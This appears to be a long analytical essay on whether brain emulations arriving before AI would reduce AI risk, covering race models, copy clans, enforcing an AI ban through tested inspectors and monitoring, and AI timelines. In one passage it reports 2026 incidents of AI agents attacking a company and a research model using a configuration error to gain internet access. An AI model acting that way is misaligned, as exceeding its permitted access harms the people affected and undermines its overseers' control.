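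But cheap workers also make AI less attractive. An AI that costs $2 an hour would save money if it replaced a person who earns $200 an hour, but not if it replaced an emulation that does the same job for $1. Hanson adds that the emulation economy would grow mainly by adding inputs, such as workers and machines, so innovation would matter less than it does in our economy. But he also expects wages to take a larger share of world income, so an AI that undercut emulations would win a very large market. Low wages may therefore delay the first profitable AI more than they reduce the eventual reward for building AI. They could also leave firms with less experience of using weak AI before strong AI arrives.

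How much a delay for safety work would set a firm back depends on whether the work needs thinking or calendar time. If the economy doubles every month, emulations running at a thousand times human speed can do ten subjective years of thinking while it grows by about 9%. Our economy grows by nearly 60% in ten years, so careful thought would set emulations back less than it would us. But their economy would grow eightfold during a three-month experiment, so a firm in a hurry would be most tempted to skip tests that faster thinking can't shorten.

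Eth worries that such a competitive world could intensify the race to build AI, and that firms might come to see important safeguards as unaffordable luxuries. This is most likely when only some firms pay for the safeguards. A firm with a $3 margin would lose $2 if it alone took a $5 precaution, whereas the whole industry could raise its prices if the precaution applied to everyone. Thin margins would also leave most firms with little to spend on a long research project, so the race might be among the largest companies, the richest clans and governments.

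### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

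A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger the maximum μ, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners, because a team gains less by giving up safety. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

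In an example with two teams, μ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by about one point. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains about 0.8 points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more dangerous, so it loses half a point on average. The gain exceeds the loss, and further cuts remain worthwhile until safety falls to 0.5, where the two are equal.

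The race now has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. If both teams could have committed to full safety, each would still have won half the time, and the race would have been worth twice as much to each.

In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose

s = μ / (en)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the AI it would build if it did.

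If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses a safety level of x / (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the greatest risks. If all the capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by more than Δ. That isn't worth doing if the leader's safety level is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least e.

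The table gives the chance of disaster in each case.

| μ | Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity and a greater role for skill always reduce the danger. More teams usually increase it, but can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. For example, if μ (the importance of skill) is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

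Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. The third and fifth rows of the table show that knowing only their own capability can be safer or more dangerous than knowing every team's, depending on the other numbers.

### Emulated teams

Hanson's economy might have fewer teams than ours, because he expects large firms and a few big cities. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he also predicts that a few suppliers would dominate each labour market, as they do in many product markets today. But if any firm can hire a thousand copies of a leading AI researcher, the cost of computers might be the only barrier to newcomers.

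Copying could also make the teams more alike, which increases the risk in the model. If every team hires copies of the same few people, their capabilities will be close together, and the leader will have only a small lead to give up for safety. This roughly corresponds to a lower μ. With two teams, full enmity and public capabilities, cutting μ from 2 to 1 raises the risk from 42% to 67%. Differences in hardware might keep the teams' capabilities further apart.

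Enmity might be lower if the researchers on both sides belong to one clan. Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than we trust our families, and expects clans to avoid having their members compete. A clan might then refuse to work for more than one team, or its members might be glad if any of their copies succeeded. But the owners may decide how much effort goes into safety, and their enmity depends on what they stand to lose. A city that expects the winner to conquer it has far more reason to mind who wins than an investor with shares in every company.

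Emulated teams would probably know a lot about each other. An emulation could judge its own ability from the records of thousands of copies who had done similar work, and a spy who stole a copy of a rival's researcher could question it about everything the original knew. The race would then be close to the public case in the table. This knowledge makes a close race more dangerous, but it lets a team that is far ahead be more careful. With full enmity, a team with a known lead of 0.8 can choose a safety level of 0.8, while two teams that know nothing would choose 0.5 if μ were 1.

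### Races that last

The teams in the model choose their safety level once, but real companies can slow down, watch their rivals and change their minds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In that model, the firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is still holding back. So secrecy may help when teams choose only once, but hurt when they need to restrain each other over time. An emulation economy seems closer to the second situation, though emulations might still need a way to monitor and enforce an agreement.

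The risk of a race also depends on how far a racer can cut its safety. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can give up all of it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a country chooses between a moratorium with full safety and a race with a safety level of 0.85. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Suppose that a disaster is worth 0, that the two countries are equally capable, and that a country which races alone is certain to win. If both keep to the moratorium, each has an expected payoff of 1 − W/2. If one breaks it, that country's expected payoff is 0.85, so both prefer the moratorium when W is below 0.3. Self-interest might be enough to prevent a race if losing means only a smaller share of a rich future, but an emulation that expects to die if a rival wins would put W much higher.

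All these models depend on the teams knowing how dangerous their AI is. A firm that would stop if it knew its AI was only 60% safe will race if it wrongly thinks the figure is 99%. The race could also select for such mistakes, because the firm that underestimates the risk most is likely to move fastest.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the 2013 model gives every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster, which assumes that a disaster hurts them all equally. Emulations might not expect equal harm. Hanson expects most of them to be short-lived copies that end or retire after a task. A copy due to end tonight has no personal stake in what an AI does next month, though it may care about its clan. An owner with backups in distant storage might expect, rightly or wrongly, to survive a disaster, and so take more risk.

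The first team to finish doesn't always win the whole market, either. Hanson thinks AI is unlikely to grow explosively in one small place and take over the world. If he is right, several firms could share the market, and coming second would be less disastrous. But this weaker pressure to race depends on AI spreading slowly, and a large stock of idle or reassignable chips could make it spread quickly.

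### The workers' stake

Emulations would have a reason to resist AI, because a successful AI could put its makers out of work along with everyone else. The race model leaves this out by assuming that a team always counts its own success as a gain. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how wages might fall too low to live on. Computers are easier to multiply than railways or factories, so AI workers could multiply much faster than the equipment they use. Each additional worker would then add less to output, and wages would fall.

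To subsist, an emulation must pay rent on the chips it runs on. AI that got more work out of each chip could pay more for it, so rents could rise while wages fell. An emulation with savings might retire to a very slow speed, where running costs little, but one without savings might have to stop running.

Whether this stake restrains a clan depends on how much of the loss the clan bears. Suppose an AI would wipe out all wages and bring its makers a fortune equal to 5% of those wages. If a clan that earns a thousandth of all wages built the AI, it would gain fifty times what it lost, while a clan that earns a tenth would lose twice what it gained. Hanson expects the thousand most productive clans to take most of the wages, which leaves them an average of less than a thousandth each. Even the larger clan should hold back only if it thinks its refusal will keep the AI from being built. If someone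 else is going to build it anyway, the clan loses its wages either way, so it does better to build the AI itself and gain the fortune.

The clans that do AI research might have more power. If three of them supplied nearly all the best researchers, they could refuse to work on anything they thought unsafe. But an employer could take a talented young emulation, give it twenty subjective years of training at a thousand times human speed, and have a replacement ready to copy in a little over a week. The strike would last longer if the employer needed the old researchers' unpublished knowledge, or if the training had to include slow experiments.

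Refusal could also make a clan smaller. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, notes from a later week of the reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader argued that emulations who cared about distracting comforts would lose out to those who cared only about their jobs. Clans with scruples about AI research could lose out in the same way. If AI took over one trade at a time, the clans might also never all have reason to object at once, because engineers might have little to fear when accountants lost their jobs.

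If only one company could make emulations early in the emulation era, it would have less reason to hurry to build AI. Suppose it charges $200 an hour for an emulated worker and pays $40 for the hardware. An AI that cut the hardware cost to $1 would raise its hourly profit from $160 to $199, a gain of $39. A newcomer with the same AI could charge $150 and gain $149, since it had no profit before. The monopolist would gain less from AI, and could pay for a great deal of safety work out of its existing profits. It would still have to worry about newcomers, and it would have this reason to wait only while its monopoly lasted.

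Biological humans race too, so competition counts against emulation-first only to the extent that emulations would race harder. Evidence from 2026 on whether competing developers will pause is mixed. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not provide adequate safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this promise with recommendations for the whole industry and plans the company could carry out whatever its rivals did. It argued that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But in August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios. Later that month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported pausing its riskier training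 environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Leading companies were therefore willing to stop for a few weeks after their own systems misbehaved, even in the year that one of them gave up its promise to stop for longer. In an economy that doubled every month, a pause of several weeks would be a much larger sacrifice.

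## Could a society of emulations hold back AI and enforce the ban?

Emulations who thought AI too dangerous to build would need a ban that bound everyone, since a voluntary pause would put those who paused at a disadvantage and rivals could ignore it. They would have to agree on the ban, catch anyone who built AI in secret, and stop the offender in time. Being able to copy and test people would help them agree and catch offenders. Stopping an offender would depend more on how well they protected their computers.

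### How a clan becomes a single agent

A ban is easier to agree on when it binds fewer decision-makers, and a copy clan might count as one decision-maker however many members it had. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if each member is ready to die for the aims they share.

The founder of such a clan should not much mind which copy survives, and Shulman thinks many people might qualify. Some agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters in survival is that someone in the future continues your memories and character. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer leaned the other way. He admits this case involves a later version of one person, while members of a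 clan would be alive at the same time. Other founders might regard each copy's death as real but worth it, as a soldier might.

Even a founder who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to make selfless copies. Before the copying, she cares equally about the two people she will become, so her own goals are best served if each cares as much about the other as about itself. She could have them trained to feel that way, but the training would have to keep working after one of them learned that it was the one to be shut down.

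Examiners would save a version of the founder that had passed their tests and keep restarting the clan's workers from it, so that experience could not change the workers' aims.

### Why such clans would spread

A clan whose members accepted deletion could start every short job with a copy of a worker at their best and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks shorter than an hour. The clan could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, build its next generation from the best and delete the rest. Emulations who cared mostly about their own survival would try to escape such treatment.

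A united clan could also resist temptations that a looser group would give in to. Suppose it discovers how to train much better engineers. If those engineers copied themselves freely, their wages would soon fall to the cost of hardware, and the clan would earn very little from the discovery. Members who shared the clan's aims could limit their numbers to keep their wages high, without a patent or a court. Refusing to build AI takes the same willingness to give up a private gain for the group.

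Once competition has pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, a small advantage can be decisive, because the more productive clan can pay more for chips than other emulations can earn by running on them. If a clan starts with 1% of the world's chips and its holdings grow 5% a week relative to everyone else's, it will own most of the chips in less than two years. A government could forbid the practices that made this possible, but Shulman points out that it might then fall behind a country that allowed them, and have to give way.

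Nothing in this process favours clans that are careful about AI. Hanson (1994) suggested in *If Uploads Come First* that fast, cheap copying could make evolution strongly influence human values again. Evolution would select for loyalty to the clan and eagerness to multiply, and a clan with both traits might be united in wanting AI as soon as possible.

### From clans to a singleton

If one clan or alliance gained lasting control of the world, it would be a singleton, and it could ban AI without anyone else's agreement. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* includes dangerous arms races among the coordination problems that matter most for humanity's future. Shulman thinks emulations would have a strong motive to create a singleton. If clans that fall slightly behind lose the hardware they run on, they can hardly refuse changes to their members' minds that raise output, even changes that might drive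 those members mad or alter what they care about. A singleton could forbid everyone from making such changes.

Shulman expects superorganisms to make a singleton easier to form. He thinks this raises the risk that a ruler with bad values takes over permanently, but lowers the risk that unrestrained competition destroys most of what people value. He also worries that competition could change the clans before anyone united them, so he recommends choosing and shaping the earliest emulations very carefully. Enforcing a ban on AI would leave even less time, because the clans would have to unite before any of them built an AI.

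Other software could organise itself in this way too. Shulman (2010) applied the argument to related intelligent programs in general in a talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Copies of a secretly built AI might therefore work together as closely as the clans trying to stop them.

### Where the unity gives out

In his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies to Shulman that a single brain has more unified aims than a family, and a firm more than a nation. Evolution and human organisations have often achieved loyalty on a small scale but much less of it on a large scale, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain.

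One drawback of keeping a clan of emulations alike would be lost skill. Suppose two copies of one person spend thirty subjective years working, one as an accountant and the other as an engineer. Each will become good at the job, and they may come to want different things. Hanson doubts that anyone could easily merge what they have learned into one mind. The clan could keep its members alike by using only short-lived copies of one central emulation, but it would innovate less, and that emulation would be worse at most jobs than a specialist.

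Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains that Shulman expects from self-sacrifice. An emulation could agree before being copied that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. This argument is convincing for ordinary work, where a court can settle disputes afterwards, but less so for a ban on AI, because there may be no court left after someone breaks the ban. Shared aims therefore matter more to a society trying to hold back AI than to one that only wants to run an economy.

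The clan's members may not need to agree on much, either. The accountant and the engineer can disagree about politics and money and still both refuse to build AI. Hanson accepts that workers copied from the same trained emulation would coordinate a little better than others, but sees no reason to expect this to extend to a whole civilisation. A reader of his post added that what the members value matters more than whether they all value it. If every copy believes that the individual comes first, the clan will be no more united than strangers are.

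Even perfectly united clans would have to deal with each other. Shulman thinks a superorganism would be more willing than other powers to risk a war that killed most of its members, because it could replace them. Clans might be worse than nations at keeping the peace with their neighbours, even if they were better at keeping order among their own members.

Copying also spreads one person's weaknesses. A billion police officers copied from the same emulation will have the same blind spots, and a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest. A criminal with a stolen copy could try a million lies on it, restarting it after each failure, until one succeeded. The most dangerous shared weakness might be an honest mistake. If a bad argument convinces the officers that AI is now safe, none of them will object, and the ban will end.

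### Catching a cheat

Emulations could know more about their officials than any human government knows about its own. If examiners offered a staged bribe to a thousand fresh copies of an inspector and every copy refused, the examiners could be 95% confident that the inspector would accept fewer than about three in a thousand such bribes.

Guarding against superintelligence requires much more certainty. To show with the same confidence that the inspector's chance of betrayal is below 1 in 100,000 per subjective year, the examiners would need about 300,000 subjective years of tests without a betrayal. Three thousand copies running at a hundred times human speed could complete these tests in one calendar year. That would take a lot of resources, but a society of many millions of emulations could supply them.

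The tests would also have to look real, because a disloyal inspector who recognised one would act loyal. An inspector who knows that most bribes are fake, but can't tell which, has good reason to refuse a real one. Shulman suggests that examiners could also look for signs of disloyalty in the software itself. To do so, they would have to know how a brain represents loyalty, and engineers could build a working emulation without learning that.

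Rival clans wouldn't trust each other's inspectors, however well tested, so Shulman proposes mixed teams. Each clan that signs the treaty supplies some members, and the team works inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. The members watch the same sensory feeds, and each can alert the outside world independently. Their messages are short and public, which makes it hard to smuggle out secrets in code. The organisers regularly restore the inspectors to saved states, so that they forget what they have seen. A country could then let the team in without worrying that its rivals would use the information to plan an attack.

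Mixed teams would also be harder to fool. If inspectors from three clans each miss a tenth of violations for unrelated reasons, only one violation in a thousand will get past all three. The extra inspectors add little if a disguise that fools one of them would fool the others too.

But this forgetting also makes some secret AI projects harder to detect. The only signs of a project might be small oddities spread over a year, such as an engineer who is often missing or a purchase that makes little sense. An inspector who returns to a saved state every evening would not remember enough of them to grow suspicious. Someone would have to keep a record of the oddities, and short public messages leave little room for one.

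Inspectors also have to think as fast as the people they inspect. Suppose a secret project needs five subjective years to build superintelligence, and an inspection team has a 50% chance of finding it in each year the team experiences. If both run at the same speed, the project has about a 3% chance of finishing undiscovered. If the project runs at a hundred times human speed and the inspectors are biological humans, the project takes 18 days, and its chance of finishing undiscovered is about 97%.

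Training an AI takes chips, so a regulator could help enforce the ban by requiring data centres to log what their chips are doing. But if an AI worker needed only a hundredth of the hardware that an emulation does, a data centre licensed for a thousand emulations could secretly replace ten of them with a thousand AI workers. An auditor might catch this by checking at random times that each registered emulation was really running.

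Logs would be less useful against research that is mostly thinking. A group of licensed emulations designing an AI in their heads would use the same chips in the same way as a group designing bridges. The project might leave no trace in the logs until it ran its first experiment, and by then it could be nearly finished.

### Stopping it in time

After inspectors find a secret project, they have to shut it down before it finishes, and physical action is slow. If a police raid takes six hours, emulations running at a hundred times human speed can do another 25 days of work before it arrives. At a thousand times human speed, they can do 250 days of work. The police would want a switch that halts chips remotely, but anyone who stole control of it could also halt the police, who run on chips themselves.

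Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the risks of emulation depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They frame this as a question about property rights in CPU cycles, the basic units of work a processor does. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce those rights, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing power is easy to steal.

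Theft of chips would undermine a ban on AI because it would let an outlaw avoid licensing and logging. If AI were a hundred times as efficient as emulations, a thief who took 1% of the chips could run as many AI workers as there had been emulations in the world. The police would be software too, so someone who broke into their computers could delete them or rewrite their loyalties in a single night, which no one has ever been able to do to a human police force.

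More thinking time would help both defenders and attackers. Defenders could spend a subjective century checking one important program line by line, while attackers could spend as long looking for a mistake the defenders had missed. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively point to some arguments that the computers running emulations could be kept secure.

A large clan would be harder to stop than a thief. The police can cut off a stolen data centre, but a clan that owns a tenth of the world's chips may have its own army and weapons of mass destruction. The other clans could stop it only by threatening war, and it might be willing to fight. So if power is concentrated in a few clans, breaches of the ban may be rarer, but each will be harder to stop.

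The enforcers may also have no second chance. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses a similar problem in space, where distances are so great that nobody could punish a colony in time if it seized others' resources. It proposes putting a superintelligent guard aboard every probe to prevent violations. Emulations policing a ban on AI would also need to stop violations before they happen, but they couldn't use superintelligent guards, because the ban would forbid them.

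### How long would the ban have to hold?

Suppose a thousand independent actors are able to build AI, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking the ban in any subjective year. At human speed, the chance that at least one breaks it in a calendar year is about 1%. If they all run at a hundred times human speed, a calendar year contains a hundred subjective years, and the chance rises to 63%. At that speed, with only ten clans, each acting as a unit and as reliable as one of the thousand actors, the chance would be about 1%.

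| Speed compared with humans | Chance of a breach in a calendar year, 1,000 actors | 10 clans |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

The table counts attempts, and good inspectors would stop most of them. If each attempt had a 3% chance of going undiscovered, as in the earlier example, and the police stopped every project they found, the 63% would fall to about 3%. This assumes that building superintelligence takes five subjective years. If it took one, half of the attempts would succeed, and the chance of a successful breach would be 39%.

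The figure for ten clans depends on each clan being as reliable as a single small actor, which may be optimistic. A clan with a tenth of the world's wealth has more to gain from AI and less to fear from the police. It could also contain factions that act on their own. If each clan's chance of breaking the ban were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the overall risk of a violation would be about the same as with the thousand small actors.

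Emulations would also use the extra subjective time to work on safety, so high speed is not as bad as it looks in the table. With a thousand actors, the chance of a breach is about 1% for each subjective year of research, however fast everyone thinks. Over fifty subjective years, the chance of a breach would be 39%, whether those years took half a century at human speed or six months at a hundred times human speed.

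Speed does matter if the safety research includes work that faster thinking can't shorten, such as experiments that take five calendar years. Emulations running at a hundred times human speed would have to keep the ban for five hundred subjective years, longer than most human constitutions have lasted. The chance of a breach would then be over 99% with a thousand actors and about 5% with ten clans. Slower emulations would have fewer chances to break the ban during the experiments. This fits Eckersley and Sandberg's broader view that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, when slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

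### Open or closed technology?

The number of actors depends partly on who has access to emulation technology. A monopoly or strict regulation would help keep enhancement slow and careful, and would also make a ban on AI easier to maintain. In the example above, opening the technology to a thousand actors instead of ten raises the yearly chance of a breach from 1% to 63%.

Eckersley and Sandberg think that making emulation technology open would make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. If those computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may be more dangerous. They lean towards thinking that security is possible, so they tentatively favour open scientific methods and open-source software.

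The disagreement is partly about whom to fear. People who mainly worry that a careless group will have an accident want fewer groups, while people who mainly worry about a malicious owner may not want to give one group a monopoly. But a government could publish the emulation software so that anyone could check it for flaws, and still require a licence to run it on many chips. Shulman's mixed teams rely on something like this, since no clan would trust a monitoring program that it couldn't read.

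Restricting access at first may also make sense if nobody yet knows how secure the computers will be, because a government can open up the technology later but can't take back software that everyone has already copied. The danger is that whoever holds the monopoly may become unwilling to give it up.

### What enforcement would cost

A force able to enforce the ban could enforce almost anything else. Shulman notes that there might be as many loyal copies as other residents. In Salamon and Shulman's talk, Salamon remarks that Big Brother, the ruler in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, could restart people from disk to keep their goals as he wanted them. She also shows a picture of the Panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Emulations would allow much closer control, because a guard could test a copy of a prisoner to find out what the prisoner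 would do next.

Resetting officers would protect a good government and a bad one equally well. A human police officer may slowly realise that the orders have become unjust and refuse to obey or tell a journalist. An officer reset to the same saved state every morning would trust the government as much as on the day of the scan, however much it had changed since. Tyrannies have sometimes fallen because soldiers stopped obeying, and a tyrant would have much less reason to fear this from officers who are reset.

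Suppose the emulation transition has a 10% chance of catastrophe, and enforcing the ban would cut the later risk from AI from 25% to 10%. If enforcement added no danger, the total risk would fall from 32.5% to 19%. Enforcement would stop being worthwhile if the danger of a permanent tyranny added 13.5 percentage points to that total. Someone who thinks a world government with perfect police would probably become a tyranny should therefore reject enforcement, even if the ban would work.

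Enforcing the ban might also harm the enforcers. If a million inspectors return to their saved states every day, they lose all memory of 365 million working days a year. People who agree with Parfit may think this no worse than forgetting a night of heavy drinking. On a narrower view of personal identity, it is killing on an enormous scale. *Can software suffer?* (2014), an article about Sandberg's work on the ethics of emulation, raises the question of what it means to "kill" one version of a person while others keep running.

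Consent would help only up to a point. The founder may have agreed to everything, and each copy will remember agreeing, but a copy could still change its mind after a good day. Deleting it anyway would mean overruling the only person who will lose that day. Keeping it running would leave the organisers with an inspector who remembers another country's secrets and whose loyalty may have begun to drift. They could store the copy instead, but they would then have to decide whether to ever restart it.

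Testing would raise similar problems. The 300,000 subjective years of tests would have to include frightening threats as well as bribes, because a real criminal might threaten an inspector's family. Some copies would spend their whole existence in a staged emergency. Sandberg, quoted by Gizmodo, warns that emulations might have rights but have lives not worth living, or be unable to say what they want. He also worries that they would lack privacy and other people could edit or erase them instantly. The ban's enforcers would routinely need to do several of these things.

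## Would emulations ever build superintelligence from scratch?

Even without a lasting ban, the second transition might never happen. Building superintelligence from scratch might be too hard even for emulations. They might also keep enhancing themselves until they were superintelligent, and then have no use for a mind designed from scratch. Each possibility could raise q, the chance that the second transition never happens, and a high q would make it much easier to justify getting emulations first.

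### Two to four centuries

Hanson expected building AI from scratch to be very hard. He worked in AI research for nine years, starting in the 1980s, and later asked other veterans how much progress their own subfields had made in twenty years. He told io9 that they typically answered 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability, with no sign of speeding up. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

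Hanson thinks AI is so far from human level because a mind is "a vast storehouse of tricks" rather than a few general methods. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which he compares brains to cities and economies, where the overall design matters less than a mass of useful detail. Emulation would copy that detail without anyone having to understand it, so he expected emulations within about a century. He guessed that AI would still be less than halfway to human level by then.

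Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, recommended the book in a long review but rejected this estimate. He complained that Hanson trusted informal conversations over published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years. Hanson demanded much less evidence for brain emulation, relying on a few hopeful articles by futurists.

Alexander also expected AI progress to speed up as the economy grew and more money went into research. Hanson argues in his book that extra funding usually brings much less than proportionate progress, but Alexander found that the study behind this claim was about government spending on crop research. If Alexander is right, emulated researchers should develop AI soon, because their economy would grow far faster than ours and they could copy themselves.

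In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson claims less expertise on whether emulations will come first than on what would happen if they did, and he doesn't defend the dates.

### Centuries of research in a few months

Suppose de novo AI needs another 300 years of research at the present pace. If the same number of researchers thought a thousand times faster and never had to wait for an experiment, they would finish in just under four months.

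Some of Hanson's critics go much further. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he sets out their argument with a million emulated researchers, each a hundred times as good as today's average researcher and running at a million times human speed. If they replaced a thousand average researchers, progress would be a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

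Hanson replies that a million emulations at that speed would cost at least as much to run as a trillion at human speed, so the emulation economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them. He also doubts that copies of a researcher who publishes a hundred times as many papers as average would do equally well in another field. He adds that most useful innovation doesn't come from formal research.

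His own estimate ties AI progress to the growth of the whole economy. At today's rate of one doubling every fifteen years, three centuries is twenty doublings. If emulations arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, and an economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months.

He considers two adjustments. Researchers could inspect emulated brains and experiment on them, which might help AI research in particular. He doubts that this would double its speed relative to other fields, because it is hard to learn much from someone else's tangled code. Even if it did, five doublings would remain. However, half of the economy's growth might come from making more emulations, and then ten doublings' worth of innovation would take twenty doublings of the economy.

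| Assumption about the remaining 150 years of research | Calendar time | Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same number of researchers, a thousand times faster, no waiting | 2 months | 150 years |
| AI research gains on other fields by a factor of two | 5 months | 420 years |
| AI research keeps pace with the economy | 10 months | 830 years |
| Half of growth comes from making more emulations | 20 months | 1,700 years |

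Hanson gives at least 1,000 subjective years where the table has 830, because he assumes that emulations run fast enough to fit a hundred-year career into each doubling. He focuses on the subjective column because he wants to show that the emulation era would be long enough to deserve a book. The calendar column matters more for q, and there his estimates are close to his critics'. Even on his slower figure, de novo AI arrives within two years.

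In *Chace on Age of Em*, a reply to another critic, Hanson dates the start of the era to when emulations become cheaper than humans for most jobs. Expensive early emulations could already have been doing AI research for years by then, and if they were good at it, they might have built superintelligence before the era began.

Hanson has another reason to expect a short era. In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, he observes that the human economy doubled roughly seven to ten times in each of the foraging, farming and industrial eras. If the pattern holds, an emulation economy that doubled every month or so would be due for another upheaval after a year or two, perhaps leading to an era in which the economy doubles in hours. Hanson admits that he is extrapolating from a few data points that nobody understands well. He doesn't claim that de novo AI would cause the upheaval. When MIT IDE asked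 him what would come next, he said "something else may happen, I know not what".

The difficulty of building AI would mostly delay the second transition. It could prevent the transition only if research stopped for good before it reached AI. This is conceivable because the economy can't keep doubling every month. A century of monthly doubling would multiply it by about 10³⁶¹, far beyond anything physics allows, so growth would have to slow drastically within decades at most. If emulations still hadn't built AI by then, they might go on for a very long time without it, but they would have failed despite having vastly more resources than humans have ever had.

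### What happened to the estimate

Hanson's veterans implied that AI would cover another 2.5% to 5% of the distance to human ability in a decade. Progress since then is hard to reconcile with that. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at about three and a half minutes. By May 2026, METR had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tests can reliably measure.

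AI also does some of the research on better AI. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them 1.25 times as productive at coding, and seven months later, 4 times. The update warns that employees probably overestimate this. It also cites a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI multiplies the labour in AI research as a whole by only 1.7. Even a factor of 1.7 is large for a technology that was supposed to be centuries from maturity.

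None of these figures measures how far AI still has to go. *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on Alexander's site, still describes AI as confused and prone to hallucination. But it argues, based on METR's trend and similar evidence, that AI will reach human-level performance near the early end of the post's forecast range. It also says nobody knows how much faster progress will be once AI improves itself. Expert opinion isn't much of a guide either. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that many experts became sceptical of short timelines in 2025, then suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion early in 2026.

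Hanson has held to his view through some of this progress. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written after GPT-3 but before the latest systems, he put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150 and thought emulation "a bit more likely" than language models to get there first. He had seen impressive demonstrations in every decade and no longer trusted them. He preferred to watch the share of the world's income going to AI, which was very small.

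That is a sensible test of what AI has already done, but it would give little warning of what comes next. A system that can do 90% of a job may earn little while a person still has to do the rest, then earn nearly the whole wage once it can do the last 10%. Progress also attracts money. J Storrs Hall, commenting on Muehlhauser's post in 2016, recalled that investment in aviation rose sharply after the Wright brothers showed their machine worked, and thought something similar was starting in AI. If so, Hanson's veterans were reporting the pace of a small field before investment in it surged.

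The premise that de novo AI is centuries away therefore looks wrong in 2026, though parts of the problem may still prove hard. If emulations arrived first, perhaps because governments had held AI back, they would inherit nearly finished research. If ten years of work remained at the present pace, emulations running at a thousand times human speed could finish it in under four days, provided they never had to wait for experiments. At five times human speed, they could finish it in two years. The difficulty of building AI would then add almost nothing to q, and the emulation economy that Hanson describes might never have time to develop.

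### Can a ban last forever?

If emulations could build AI but chose not to, they would have to keep making that choice indefinitely. Salamon's talk lists the stable states that history could end in: totalitarianism, extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion and an uncontrolled one. She also mentions a "stable cessation of research", but she doesn't list a free society that never builds AI, and neither she nor Shulman describes how such a society would work.

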